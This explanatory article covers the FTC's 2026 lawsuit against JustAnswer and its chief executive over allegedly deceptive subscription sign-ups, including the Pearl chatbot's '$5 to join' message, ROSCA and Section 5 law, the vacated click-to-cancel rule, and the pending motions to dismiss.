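# The FTC's lawsuit against JustAnswer, maker of the Pearl AI search engine

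## The company, its chatbot and the law on online subscriptions

On 13 January 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is responsible for consumer protection and competition, sued JustAnswer LLC and its chief executive, Andrew Kurtzig, in federal court in San Francisco. JustAnswer runs a website where people put questions to lawyers, vets, doctors and mechanics. The FTC alleges in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) that the company told people they could join for $1 or $5, when joining also started a monthly subscription of $28 to $125. JustAnswer and Kurtzig have asked the court to dismiss the case. As of 30 June 2026, the date of the latest official record, both sides had finished their written arguments on that request, but the court had not ruled on it. No court had found by then that either defendant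 broke the law.

### What JustAnswer sells

JustAnswer sells answers from professionals. A customer describes a problem, such as a dog that will not stop scratching or a car that will not start, and an adviser in that field replies by online chat or telephone. The company verifies the advisers' credentials and calls them Experts. Kurtzig founded JustAnswer, which is an Idaho company. It had its headquarters in San Francisco until at least July 2023 and now operates virtually, with a listed address in Covina, California. On web pages that the FTC captured in August 2025, JustAnswer told visitors that it had helped over 10 million people. The FTC also cites figures from an internal company presentation, which imply somewhat under three million active users in 2022.

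Customers pay a one-time join fee of $1 or $5, plus a subscription fee that JustAnswer charges every month until they cancel. The subscription fee used to depend on the topic. According to the FTC, in October 2024 a customer who arrived with a question about a car paid $47 a month and one with a legal question paid $79, although either subscription let the customer question Experts in any field. By November 2025, the company said it charged new customers $65 a month in every category.

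The FTC alleges that the vast majority of JustAnswer's customers ask only one question. With a $5 join fee and a $65 monthly subscription fee, such a customer pays $70 for a single answer, plus $65 for each further month that the subscription continues unnoticed. Much of the dispute is about whether customers knew about these charges when they entered their card numbers.

Few customers set out to find JustAnswer by name. The FTC says that 99% of customers as of spring 2023 had signed up after clicking on a search advertisement. The advertisements lead to single-topic pages, either on JustAnswer.com or on one of the hundreds of other domains the company owns, such as AskALawyerOnCall.com, AskAVeterinarianOnline.com and AskWomensHealth.com. A March 2025 screenshot in the complaint shows two sponsored Google results for online vets that both belong to the company, one under the name JustAnswer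 and the other under the name Ask A Veterinarian Online.

JustAnswer uses the name Pearl for two things. One is the chatbot on these topic pages, which the company presents as the Expert's assistant. It asks visitors about their problem and sends them to the payment form, and its messages are central to the FTC's allegations. The other is Pearl.com, the company's AI search site, which offers AI answers with follow-up by human Experts. The FTC mentions Pearl.com only once, in a list of JustAnswer's domains.

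### Negative options

JustAnswer's subscription is what US law calls a negative option, an offer in which the seller treats the customer's silence or failure to cancel as consent to be charged. For example, when a magazine subscription renews automatically, the publisher charges the reader's card for another year unless the reader cancels.

Negative option billing is legal and very common. In a notice asking for public comment, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), the FTC grants that such offers can substantially benefit both sellers and customers. Customers don't have to reorder electricity every month, for example. Sellers keep subscribers who, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining negative option billing*, would sometimes forget to renew or decide against it if they had to reconfirm each month. The practice becomes a problem when sellers hide the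 terms, charge people who never agreed, or make cancelling hard.

The FTC sorts negative options into four types:

- prenotification plans, such as product-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and ships it unless the member declines;
- continuity plans, such as bottled water delivery, in which the customer signs up once and pays until cancelling;
- automatic renewals, like the magazine subscription;
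- trial offers, in which a free or very cheap period turns into a full-price subscription.

Rijo uses JustAnswer to illustrate the last type because of the gap between its entry price and its monthly price, but the example fits poorly. In a trial, the larger charge comes later, so a customer who notices the terms after signing up can still cancel before paying it. The FTC alleges that JustAnswer charged the first subscription fee at sign-up, together with the join fee. That makes the arrangement closer to a continuity plan with an entrance charge. A customer who discovered the subscription an hour later could stop the second month's payment but needed a refund to recover the first.

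### Section 5 and ROSCA

The FTC sued under two statutes. The older and broader is the FTC Act, whose Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A seller acts deceptively if it misrepresents a material fact, meaning one likely to affect the customer's decision, or misleads customers by omitting one. The Act defines a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC notes that several courts have held that billing people without their express informed consent is unfair in this sense.

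Section 5 does not mention subscriptions, but the FTC has drawn expectations for negative options from it through guidance and past cases. The FTC expects sellers to tell customers clearly, before they agree, that the offer is a negative option, what it costs in total and how to cancel. It also expects them to get customers' consent and honour cancellations. The FTC acknowledges that following these principles does not settle whether an offer is lawful. That depends on the particular advertisement and its net impression, meaning what the whole advertisement leads a reasonable person to believe, whatever its small print says.

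Congress wrote the second statute with online subscriptions in mind. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA, followed a Senate investigation of three companies, Affinion, Vertrue and Webloyalty, which enrolled people in membership clubs just after they had bought something else online. The clubs got the card numbers from the shops where people had made their purchases, without asking the customers for them. Rijo puts the revenue from the practice at over $1 billion, and the number of requests to reverse card payments at 1.4 million between 2006 and 2008. ROSCA banned that transfer of card details. It also laid down three duties for anyone who sells through a negative option on the internet:

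1. The seller must clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information.
2. The seller must obtain the customer's express informed consent before making the charge.
3. The seller must provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

A disclosure is legally "clear and conspicuous" if ordinary customers will notice and understand it. Customers give express informed consent when they actively agree to a charge whose terms they know. The first two duties overlap, since a customer who has missed the price can hardly have agreed to it, but they apply at different times. A seller that reveals the monthly price only after taking the card number has breached the first duty, even if the customer then reads the price and accepts it.

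The FTC brings three counts against JustAnswer, all concerning how it signs customers up. The first, under Section 5, alleges that the company misrepresented the cost of joining. The other two, under ROSCA, allege that it failed to properly disclose the material terms, namely the price, the automatic renewal and the timing of the first subscription fee, and that it failed to obtain express informed consent. The FTC does not allege a breach of ROSCA's third duty, which is to provide a simple way to cancel. This sets the case apart from the complaints about phone menus and hidden cancel buttons that dominate public discussion of subscriptions.

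The law treats a breach of ROSCA as a breach of an FTC trade regulation rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties as well as refunds and an order against future violations.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC briefly expected to have a third legal tool. It has had a Negative Option Rule since 1973, but that rule covers only prenotification plans for goods, the kind that book and record clubs used. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that only 25 sellers were still subject to it. The rule does not cover a company that sells advice by monthly subscription.

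In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much wider version of its Negative Option Rule, nicknamed the "click to cancel" rule, which covered every kind of negative option in every medium. It prohibited sellers from misrepresenting any material fact, hiding the terms, charging without express informed consent or making cancellation difficult. The vote was 3-2, with both Republican commissioners opposed (Covington, *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule*, 2025). The agency still defended the whole rule in court after Republicans took control of the commission.

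Trade associations and businesses immediately challenged the FTC's amended rule in court. They included the US Chamber of Commerce, the cable industry's association NCTA, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and an alarm company, Custom Communications. They argued that the FTC had exceeded its powers, acted arbitrarily and skipped a compulsory step. A three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) on 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply with all of it. The judges relied only on the skipped step. When a proposed rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million, the FTC must first publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives, and it had not done so. The decision restored the 1973 text. It did not affect ROSCA or Section 5, which Congress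 enacted and which do not depend on any FTC rule.

By January 2026 the FTC had no click-to-cancel rule to enforce. Even if the 2024 rule had survived, it would have been of limited use against JustAnswer. The allegations begin on 1 January 2022, and the earliest parts of the rule were due to apply only from 14 January 2025. From then on, the rule would have repeated much of what ROSCA already requires. The main gain for the FTC would probably have been more grounds for civil penalties. It is seeking them only for the alleged ROSCA violations, but under the rule a misleading claim about the join fee would itself have been a violation that could carry a penalty.

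In December 2025 two advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and the American Economic Liberties Project, petitioned the FTC for a new rule. On 11 March 2026 the agency announced an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the earliest formal stage of the process, and gave the public until 13 April to comment. The notice contains no draft rule. In it the agency asks whether a new rule is necessary or whether education, guidance and lawsuits under existing law would be enough, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) stresses. The FTC could next issue a full proposal, propose narrower amendments or, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), take no further action. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, still treats the federal rule as something to anticipate,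 and the FTC does not appear to have proposed one by early December 2026.

States and cities have filled part of the gap. Jones Day counts roughly 30 states with automatic-renewal laws, some of them stricter than the rule the court struck down. New York City announced a click-to-cancel requirement in July 2026. In *Click to cancel*, Bode doubts that local authorities will have the money and persistence to enforce such measures against large companies.

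The FTC has continued to sue under existing statutes. It received more than 90 complaints a day about negative options in 2025, up from at least 33 a day in late 2020. Its March notice lists five negative option cases begun since January 2025, including those against JustAnswer, Uber and the owner of LA Fitness, and another six settlements, including Amazon's and Instacart's. A week after the JustAnswer filing, the law firm Davis+Gilbert sent clients an alert, *A New Year, a New FTC Subscription Action* (2026), which took the case as evidence that the agency would not wait for a new rule. Later events support that view. On 2 October 2026, the FTC and two states sued a contact lens retailer under the FTC Act and ROSCA, partly over an automatic refill subscription, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026).

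### The decision to sue

In February 2023 the FTC sent JustAnswer a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents and information, about possible violations of the same two statutes. Almost three years later, the commissioners voted 2-0 to file the complaint. Five commissioners had voted on the click-to-cancel rule fifteen months earlier.

A complaint opens a lawsuit and sets out what the plaintiff intends to prove. The FTC's commissioners can file one only if they have "reason to believe" that the defendants are violating the law or are about to, and consider a case to be in the public interest. This standard is well short of proof. As usual, the FTC said in its announcement that the court will decide the case.

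The document is more detailed than that threshold requires. It runs to 26 pages before its attachments, and an unredacted copy has been in the court's file since 20 April 2026. Much of it is JustAnswer's own material, including staff emails, customer service records, test results and presentations to executives, which is harder to dismiss than an outsider's impression of a web page. But the FTC's lawyers chose the passages, and as of 30 June 2026 there had been no trial at which JustAnswer could answer them with the rest of the record.

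## The FTC's case: what customers were told and what they were charged

The FTC builds its case on one route into the service, which it calls the search ad purchase flow. A customer clicks on an advertisement, arrives at a page about a single topic, answers the chatbot's questions and fills in a payment form. Customers who start at the JustAnswer.com homepage or in the mobile app go through different screens, which the FTC does not describe. This omission does little to weaken the case, since the FTC says almost all customers come through search advertisements.

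The FTC attached screenshots from six dates between June 2022 and August 2025 to show what customers saw. It captured most of them itself, took one from the Internet Archive and got one from JustAnswer. It describes them as representative of the purchase flow since 1 January 2022, although most come from the veterinary pages. The fullest set dates from March 2025, when the agency went through the desktop screens with a question about an itching dog called Sunset.

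### From the advertisement to Pearl's last message

The FTC gives the example of a Google search for "ask a vet online." In one sponsored result, JustAnswer offered a 24-hour vet chat and home treatment options. In another, under the name Ask A Veterinarian Online, it promised no waiting room and an answered question every nine seconds. Neither result gave a price or mentioned a subscription. An advertisement for Jeep mechanics mentioned the "High Cost of Shop Repair" that customers could avoid, but not what JustAnswer charged.

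The missing prices matter to the FTC's case because customers reach the next screen with no idea what the service costs, so they have nothing to compare with the first figure they see. The FTC brings no separate count over the omission.

The advertisement led to a landing page. On a computer, a large picture with text over it filled the left side, and a chat box for Pearl, the "Veterinarian's Assistant", was on the right. The box stayed in place when the customer scrolled. On a phone, it filled the whole screen. The FTC says JustAnswer requires customers to go through Pearl before they can use the service.

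Below the first screen, the desktop page of March 2025 covered grooming discounts, pet food, how a consultation works and what other customers thought of it. The text mentioned a "membership" several times. The last panel invited visitors to join, with the words "Cancel anytime. No commitments", and the footer had a link marked "Pricing". A careful reader could have worked out that this was a subscription and looked for its price. But customers didn't need to scroll to reach the chat box, which was on the first screen. According to JustAnswer's scrolling data, cited by the FTC, fewer than half of the customers who signed up scrolled at all on the landing pages, and fewer than 10% reached the bottom.

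Pearl first asked how it could help. When the FTC typed that the dog would not stop itching, Pearl said it was sorry to hear this and asked for the dog's breed, age and name. Later it said the vet could help with Sunset's itching and asked whether the customer would prefer a phone call or an online chat. After the customer chose chat, Pearl sent a message that is central to much of the case: "Here's a secure form to join JustAnswer for $5 (fully-refundable)." It added that it would tell the vet about the situation while the customer filled in the form, and then connect the two.

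The FTC alleges that Pearl has sent customers to the payment form with a message like this since at least January 2022, using $1 or $5 depending on the join fee at the time. The agency argues that a reasonable person reading it would believe that $5 buys an answer from a vet.

It is natural to read the $5 as the price of a single consultation. By this point the customer has described the problem, learned that a vet can help and chosen how to talk to one, and Pearl has mentioned no other price. The promise to brief the vet in the meantime makes the form look like the last step in that purchase. The word "join" is the only hint of a longer commitment, and people also use it for things they pay for once.

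As written, the words in brackets cover the $5, though they suggest that an unhappy customer would lose nothing. The FTC alleges that JustAnswer generally refused to refund the much larger subscription fee to people who said they had not known about it, unless they threatened legal action, a payment dispute or a bad review.

### The payment form

On a computer, the form appeared to the left of the chat under the heading "Ask a vet about Sunset's itching now". It had fields for an email address, card number, expiry date, security code and postal code. Pearl's $5 message stayed visible on the right while the customer filled in the form. A block of small print appeared below the fields, followed by a large, brightly coloured button labelled "Confirm now".

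The form mentioned the subscription only in the small print. By clicking the button, customers agreed to the terms of service and privacy policy, the one-time join fee, and "a $39 monthly membership fee today and each ...". The text said they could cancel through their account page to avoid future charges. It did not repeat the amount of the join fee, which customers had to get from Pearl's message on the other side of the screen. The screenshot shows no total, so customers had to find both figures and add them to learn that they would be charged $44.

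The phone version was a single column. The form opened directly below Pearl's message and the page scrolled down to it automatically, so the customer saw, in order, the $5 offer, the card fields, the small print and a large red button. The monthly fee on the August 2025 phone form appears to be $55.

On both devices, the small print was between the card fields and the button, so customers had to go past it to pay. This placement is the detail of the page that most helps JustAnswer, and the company relies on it, according to MLex's *JustAnswer moves to dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups* (2026).

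The FTC argues that the text still fails because most customers will not notice it. The text is much smaller than almost everything else on the page, including Pearl's message. JustAnswer put the monthly fee in bold, but the agency says it was still hard to see beside the larger lettering. The FTC adds that customers who do notice the text are unlikely to understand it, because it "flatly contradicts" the offer to join for $5.

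The screenshots strongly support the claim about size. The claim about understanding is harder to accept for customers who read the sentence, since "$39" and "today" are plain words. It is more persuasive for customers who skim, because someone who has just seen a price of $5 may assume the monthly membership is optional or starts later.

The small print also linked to the terms of service, which contained the pricing. The FTC gives this little weight because customers could sign up without opening the link, and those who opened it faced a long, dense document with the subscription fees nearly halfway down.

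### What the customer paid

The March 2025 customer paid $44 on the first day, a $5 join fee plus a $39 subscription fee. This was almost nine times the figure in Pearl's message. Two months later, the third monthly charge brought the total to $122. In general, a customer pays the join fee once and the subscription fee every month, starting on the day of sign-up.

The table below applies this to the fees on the FTC's screenshots and to the $65 that JustAnswer said it charged new customers by November 2025. The last row assumes the join fee was still $5.

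| Date and topic | Join fee | Monthly fee | First day | After 3 monthly charges | After 12 monthly charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, appliance repair | $1 | $37 | $38 | $112 | $445 |
| October 2022, general | $1 | $50 | $51 | $151 | $601 |
| March 2025, vet (desktop) | $5 | $39 | $44 | $122 | $473 |
| August 2025, vet (phone) | $5 | $55 | $60 | $170 | $665 |
| November 2025, all topics | $5 | $65 | $70 | $200 | $785 |

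Some customers paid more than this. The FTC puts the highest monthly fee in the period at $125. At that rate, a customer who also paid a $5 join fee would be charged $130 on the first day and a total of $1,505 after twelve monthly charges. The $79 upper limit given in Michigan Public's early report, *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* (2026), was only the October 2024 price for legal questions.

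Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the agency's announcement that JustAnswer's tactics "obscured the true price of its services" and so kept customers from making an informed choice about whether they were worth it. The FTC does not argue that the price itself is too high. A December 2024 JustAnswer landing page put the average saving from each vet's answer at $220, and an owner with several sick animals might think $39 a month a bargain. But on the FTC's view, a customer who got excellent advice about an itching dog for $44 was still deceived if they thought they were paying $5.

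### How the screens changed

JustAnswer changed its landing pages and payment forms several times after January 2022. The FTC alleges that none of these changes ended the deception and that the later ones made it worse.

The oldest form in the complaint is from June 2022 and concerns appliance repair. It had a checkbox and small print above a "Connect now" button. The small print had customers accept the terms of service and acknowledge that the membership would renew automatically until they cancelled. The FTC objects that the text mentioned a membership and charges but not the subscription fee, and that JustAnswer had checked the box in advance, so customers could continue without touching it.

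According to the FTC, a version of the form introduced in about late 2022 showed the monthly fee in a subheading above the card fields. On the October 2022 form, this line read "Unlimited conversations—one-time $1 join fee and $50/month. Cancel anytime." It is the clearest disclosure in the complaint because it stated both fees together, near the top of the form, before the customer typed a card number. The panel beside the form listed "Membership Benefits" such as travel protection and financial guidance, where the March 2025 form showed Pearl's $5 message.

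The FTC alleges that by about mid-2024, JustAnswer had removed the subheading from most of the payment forms in the purchase flow, leaving the small print above the button as the only mention of the monthly fee. The complaint shows the October 2022 and March 2025 forms side by side, with a red arrow marking the removed line.

JustAnswer also removed the price from its landing pages. In January 2023, a heading partway down the veterinary page read "Only $33/month. Cancel anytime." By December 2024, the heading in the same place read "Save monthly. Cancel anytime," above nearly the same paragraph about the cost of vet visits. The FTC concedes that few people would have scrolled down to the earlier heading, but objects that the company removed even that disclosure.

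The comparison is among the agency's best evidence because both forms are JustAnswer's own. The company could fit both fees into one line above the card fields, since it had done so. The FTC suggests a commercial reason for saying less, citing a 2021 A/B test in which mentioning a monthly plan reduced sign-ups.

The FTC's screenshot of the June 2022 form shows the pre-checked box and, above the card fields, a subheading reading "$1 join fee and $37/month". But the FTC's description of that form discusses only the text beside the box, and it dates the subheading from later that year. The FTC provides no screenshots from between January 2023 and December 2024, so the screenshots cannot confirm when the subheading was removed.

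If the mid-2024 date is right, some customers' payment forms showed the monthly fee above the card fields for about two years. For that period, the FTC has to show that Pearl's message misled people even though the form stated the price fairly plainly, which is harder than proving its case about the 2025 forms. The FTC answers that customers complained in consistently high numbers even when the fee appeared in larger print.

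The phrase "rampant consumer deception" in Michigan Public's headline comes from this argument about the screens. The word "rampant" does not appear in any of the three counts. The complaint alleges that, despite "their knowledge of rampant consumer deception", JustAnswer and Kurtzig chose not to change the purchase flow to prevent it. It then accuses the company of making the flow more deceptive by cutting information about the price. The FTC is taking the deception for granted here to allege that JustAnswer and Kurtzig knew about it, because their knowledge bears on civil penalties and on Kurtzig's own liability.

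In January, the first public version of the FTC's complaint showed the phrase but little of the evidence for it. Redactions covered the scrolling data, the complaint totals and nearly all the internal company records. The unredacted copy of 20 April includes this material.

### The three counts

The FTC alleges that JustAnswer misled hundreds of thousands of customers. It does not allege that every customer was misled, since each count begins with the words "in numerous instances".

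In Count I, a misrepresentation claim under Section 5, the FTC alleges that the defendants represented, "expressly or by implication", that a single small payment, such as $1 or $5, was enough to join JustAnswer and get an answer. It says this was false or misleading because customers also had to pay the subscription fee before they could use the service.

The main evidence for this count is Pearl's last message, which offered the form for $5 and promised to put the customer through to the vet. The count likewise concerns joining and getting an answer together, and if the FTC is right about the billing, nobody could get the vet's answer for $5 alone. JustAnswer can point out that the message was literally accurate, because $5 was the join fee. But the count also covers implied claims, so the FTC can rely on the message's net impression even if each word is defensible.

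In Count II, the FTC alleges that the defendants violated ROSCA by failing to disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining customers' billing information.

The March 2025 form included all three terms that the FTC names: the price ("$39"), the automatic renewal ("each month until I cancel") and the timing of the first charge ("today"). The dispute over that form is about the size of the text, its position and whether Pearl's message distracted from it. Position matters because JustAnswer has to disclose the terms before it obtains the customer's billing information. A customer filling in the form from top to bottom would enter a card number before reaching the monthly fee. JustAnswer could reply that it does not obtain the number until the customer presses the button, and that the fee is on the screen before then. The 2022 forms largely avoid this problem because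 their subheading is above the card fields.

In Count III, the FTC alleges that the defendants violated ROSCA by failing to obtain customers' express informed consent before charging their credit cards, debit cards, bank accounts or other financial accounts.

On the 2025 forms, customers showed agreement only by clicking "Confirm now". That click submitted their payment details, accepted the terms of service and started the subscription, but the button's label referred to none of these. A customer who believed they were confirming a $5 payment would have clicked it as readily as one who wanted a monthly plan, so the click alone is poor evidence of what the customer agreed to buy.

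The two ROSCA counts could have different outcomes for the June 2022 form. The form showed the monthly fee above the card fields, which supports JustAnswer's case on disclosure. But its pre-checked box is weak evidence of consent, since customers who left it untouched had not used it to agree to anything. To show consent, the company would have to rely on customers clicking "Connect now", a label that suggests reaching an Expert more than starting a subscription.

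### Confusion over cancellation

No count in the FTC's complaint concerns cancellation, though some commentary has missed this. BakerHostetler's *Wondering if the FTC Is Moving Away from ROSCA Enforcement?*, a law firm's note written the week after the filing, correctly observes that the complaint "focuses solely on the sign-up flow". Another firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *FTC Sues JustAnswer for Deceptive Subscription Practices*, wrongly says the FTC alleged that confusing screens and buried disclosures also made it hard for customers to cancel. The summary also refers to a "proposed settlement order", but the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists no settlement with JustAnswer as of 30 June 2026. The report lists the alleged conduct as the one-time fee claim and the failures of disclosure and consent.

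The complaint contains little about cancelling, but what is there suggests that customers could do it without much trouble. The small print on the March 2025 form directed them to their account page. The FTC quotes one past customer who cancelled on noticing the charges but could not get a refund for the months already paid. Michigan Public reported that, according to a JustAnswer spokesman, customers can cancel by phone, live chat or email, or with one click on the website. Even if this is true, it does not answer any of the three counts.

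## The defence of JustAnswer and Kurtzig

JustAnswer denies that its sign-up process is deceptive or unlawful. It has defended the process in statements to the press and, since March 2026, in a motion to dismiss the lawsuit. Kurtzig has filed his own motion.

### The company's public statements

Michigan Public quoted JustAnswer's spokesman, Ashe Reardon, on the day the FTC sued. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, later printed a longer version of the statement. The company says there that it has helped millions of people get professional advice for less than traditional providers charge. It also says it publishes its "pricing and model upfront", makes cancelling simple and has "met or exceeded all legal disclosure requirements".

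The claim that pricing is "upfront" has some support in the FTC's complaint. The FTC accepts that the website gives "limited information about the required monthly subscription", and every payment form pictured in the complaint shows the monthly fee somewhere above the payment button. The claim is harder to defend if "upfront" means at the start, because the search advertisements gave no price and the March 2025 landing page gave it only through a link in the footer.

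JustAnswer may since have changed its site. *FTC Sues JustAnswer for ‘Deceiving’ Customers Into Costly Monthly Subscriptions*, an article from AARP, the US organisation for older people, notes that the site now displays its pricing prominently. It does not say on which page, and nearly all customers arrive through search advertisements and may never see the homepage. It also describes a 67-year-old woman who paid $5 in late January, about two weeks after the FTC sued, without noticing that she was also starting a subscription. Even a complete redesign would help only future customers, so it could weaken the FTC's case for an injunction, which would govern future conduct, but not its claims for money over past charges.

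Easy cancellation does not rebut the three counts, but it could affect how much money is at stake. If cancelling takes one click, as the company says, a customer who promptly notices the first charge loses only the join fee and one month's subscription.

The company also said it was disappointed by the lawsuit and had "engaged constructively with the FTC for nearly three years". This means the company had known since February 2023 that the FTC was examining its subscriptions. The FTC alleges that during this period, in about mid-2024, JustAnswer removed the monthly fee from the top of most payment forms.

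In January JustAnswer said it looked forward to "productively advancing this matter". In a later version of the statement, which its lawyer Brian Bartlett sent to AARP, the phrase was "productively resolving the matter". The company may have become more open to a settlement, though one changed verb is weak evidence of that.

### What a motion to dismiss tests

In a motion to dismiss, a defendant argues that the complaint describes no violation even if all the facts it alleges are true. The judge therefore assumes those facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, but does not have to accept the plaintiff's legal conclusions. For example, if the FTC alleges that the small print was much smaller than the text around it, the judge accepts that but still considers whether it was too small to be lawful.

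At this stage, JustAnswer cannot call witnesses or present surveys of customers who understood the fee. It also cannot yet dispute the FTC's figure of more than 679,000 complaints from customers who said they did not know they had a recurring membership, so it has to argue that its forms were lawful even if that figure is correct.

The FTC's screenshots make it a little easier for JustAnswer to win without a trial. Because the agency attached them to its complaint, the judge may treat them as part of it and rely on them where they contradict the FTC's description. JustAnswer can ask the judge to look at the form and conclude that a reasonable customer would have seen the fee.

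Judges sometimes decide such points early. In the FTC's case over the Uber One subscription, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) granted part of Uber's motion and denied the rest. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, the judge held that the phrase "$0 delivery fee" was not misleading as a matter of law. The FTC says this was the only one of its own challenged claims that the judge dismissed. The same court is hearing the JustAnswer case, but under a different judge, who is not bound by the Uber ruling.

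Dismissal of the complaint might not end the case against JustAnswer, because judges often let plaintiffs amend a deficient complaint. This happened in the FTC's suit against the data broker Kochava, according to the agency's June 2026 status report. A judge dismissed that complaint in May 2023 but allowed the FTC to amend it. The agency filed a new version a month later, defeated two further motions and reached a settlement that the court entered in June 2026.

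If JustAnswer loses its motion to dismiss, it will have to answer the complaint, and the two sides will exchange evidence. The company could still win at trial. In the FTC's case against American Future Systems, which sold subscriptions to publications, the defendants lost their motions to dismiss in April 2021, went to trial in autumn 2023 and won on every claim in March 2024. The FTC's complaint against Doxo, an online bill payment service, included a ROSCA claim about undisclosed terms. GALA reported that a judge refused to dismiss the complaint. Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees* reports that the judge later granted partial summary judgment, meaning a ruling on some issues without a trial, and that the company agreed to pay $2.1 million.

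### JustAnswer's arguments

According to a short MLex summary of JustAnswer's motion, the company argues that its payment pages disclose the important terms, that customers consent by completing the purchase, that its practices are not deceptive and that the FTC is applying ROSCA too broadly. The summary includes little of the reasoning, but the statute and the payment forms suggest how the company would support each argument.

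JustAnswer says it clearly and conspicuously states the monthly fee, the automatic renewal and the timing of charges directly next to the "Confirm now" button. In the company's favour, the March 2025 form gave these terms in one sentence of plain English, which customers could read without opening a link. The sentence was also where a careful buyer would look before pressing a payment button. On this view, the FTC is blaming the company because some customers did not read the terms in front of them.

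The FTC objects that the text was too small and that Pearl's message contradicted it. The judge will have to decide whether the screenshots alone are enough to settle the point.

JustAnswer's argument, as MLex summarises it, best fits the 2025 forms. The June 2022 form left the monthly fee out of the text beside the button, so for that form the company would have to rely on the line above the card fields.

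The consent argument starts from the text beside the button, which begins "By clicking 'Confirm now' I agree". A customer who reads it knows what the click will mean. ROSCA requires express informed consent but does not require a separate checkbox or a second click. People routinely accept terms online by pressing a button, and a seller cannot know who has read the text. But because consent must be informed, the click won't help JustAnswer much unless it first wins the argument over disclosure.

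JustAnswer can respond to the allegation that Pearl misrepresented the cost by arguing that $5 was the true join fee and that Pearl sent customers straight to a form that stated the rest of the cost. The company can also say that the FTC has judged one message in isolation, although net impression depends on the whole purchase flow. Uber's success with "$0 delivery fee" gives this defence some support. But Uber's phrase named a single type of charge, while Pearl offered the form for $5 and promised to connect the customer with a vet.

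JustAnswer argues that the FTC is improperly adding formatting and disclosure requirements to ROSCA, an argument that could matter to many other companies. Congress required clear and conspicuous disclosure but set no type size, colour or position. If each of the FTC's objections to the payment form became a requirement, online sellers would have to follow design rules that Congress never wrote, and they could face civil penalties without having known in advance how large their text had to be. JustAnswer could add that the FTC tried to adopt more detailed rules in 2024, lost in court and should not now impose them through a lawsuit.

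This argument is strongest against a claim that a particular layout is always unlawful, which the FTC does not need to make. A court can hardly decide whether customers would notice a disclosure without considering its size, its position and what else is on the screen. The FTC can say that it is applying the existing standard to one set of screens, and that sellers can still meet that standard in other ways.

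The FTC opposed both motions on 27 April. Its status report gives the date but not the FTC's arguments, so the complaint remains the best guide to them.

### Kurtzig's motion and the request for judicial notice

Kurtzig filed his motion on the same day as the company. The FTC's status report does not give his grounds, and the published company statements do not mention him. He has good reason to argue separately, because being chief executive does not by itself make him liable for a company's violation. The FTC alleges that he approved or rejected changes to the website's wording, ordered tests of how it presented the fees and reviewed reports of complaints. He cannot contest those allegations at this stage, but he can argue that they are too general or not enough to make him personally liable.

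If the judge finds that the complaint describes no violation by JustAnswer, the claims against Kurtzig should fail too. The judge could also dismiss only the claims against Kurtzig. In the FTC's competition suit against U.S. Anesthesia Partners, according to the FTC's report, a judge in May 2024 dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson, an investment firm, but not those against the anaesthesia company.

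Recent subscription cases are less encouraging for Kurtzig. The government sued Adobe and two of its executives, and also sued the cash-advance company Dave and Jason Wilk. Both cases included ROSCA claims, and federal judges in California refused to dismiss them in May and September 2025.

JustAnswer also asked the judge to take judicial notice of certain material, which the FTC's report does not identify. The FTC opposed the request. On a motion to dismiss, judges normally consider only the complaint, its attachments and documents it relies on. Judicial notice lets them also consider facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as the existence of a public record, and defendants often use it to introduce documents the plaintiff left out. Even if the judge grants the request, it may not help JustAnswer much, because a judge can accept that a web page contained certain words without accepting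 that customers read or understood them.

### The course of the case

The main steps up to the latest official record were as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The FTC sends JustAnswer a compulsory demand for documents and information |
| 13 January 2026 | The FTC files its complaint, with parts of the public version redacted |
| 16 March 2026 | JustAnswer and Kurtzig file motions to dismiss, and JustAnswer requests judicial notice |
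| 20 April 2026 | The FTC files an unredacted complaint after the judge orders the hidden parts unsealed |
| 27 April 2026 | The FTC opposes both motions and the request |
| 11 May 2026 | The defendants file their reply |
| 30 June 2026 | The FTC's status report lists no ruling, settlement or trial date |

Michigan Public says the investigation began in 2022, when Lina Khan chaired the FTC. The company's "nearly three years" fits the formal demand of February 2023. Both dates could be right, since investigators can study a company's website and collect complaints before they send a demand. Michigan Public may instead have confused the start of the investigation with the start of the alleged conduct, on 1 January 2022.

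MLex's *Redacted ROSCA complaint against JustAnswer unsealed by US judge* (2026) reported that the unsealed passages gave new details about what the company allegedly knew. Dinzeo's *In unredacted suit against JustAnswer, US FTC points to 679,000 consumer complaints* (2026) put the complaint total in its headline. The material became public more than a month after the defendants filed their motions and a week before the FTC responded.

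JustAnswer is also defending its pricing in Australia, where the consumer regulator took it to court in September 2025 over a joining fee of AU$2 and monthly subscriptions of AU$50 to AU$90, PPC Land reports.

Judges vary widely in how long they take to rule on motions like these. According to the dates in the FTC's report, Uber got its ruling 17 days after the final brief, while Adobe waited just over four months. JustAnswer and Kurtzig were still waiting on 30 June, seven weeks after their reply. No ruling, settlement or trial date appears to have been reported by early December 2026, almost seven months after the reply. If they lose, the case could still end without a trial. Adobe answered the complaint two weeks after losing its motion, and the court entered a final settlement order eleven months later. AARP puts the value of that settlement at $150 million.

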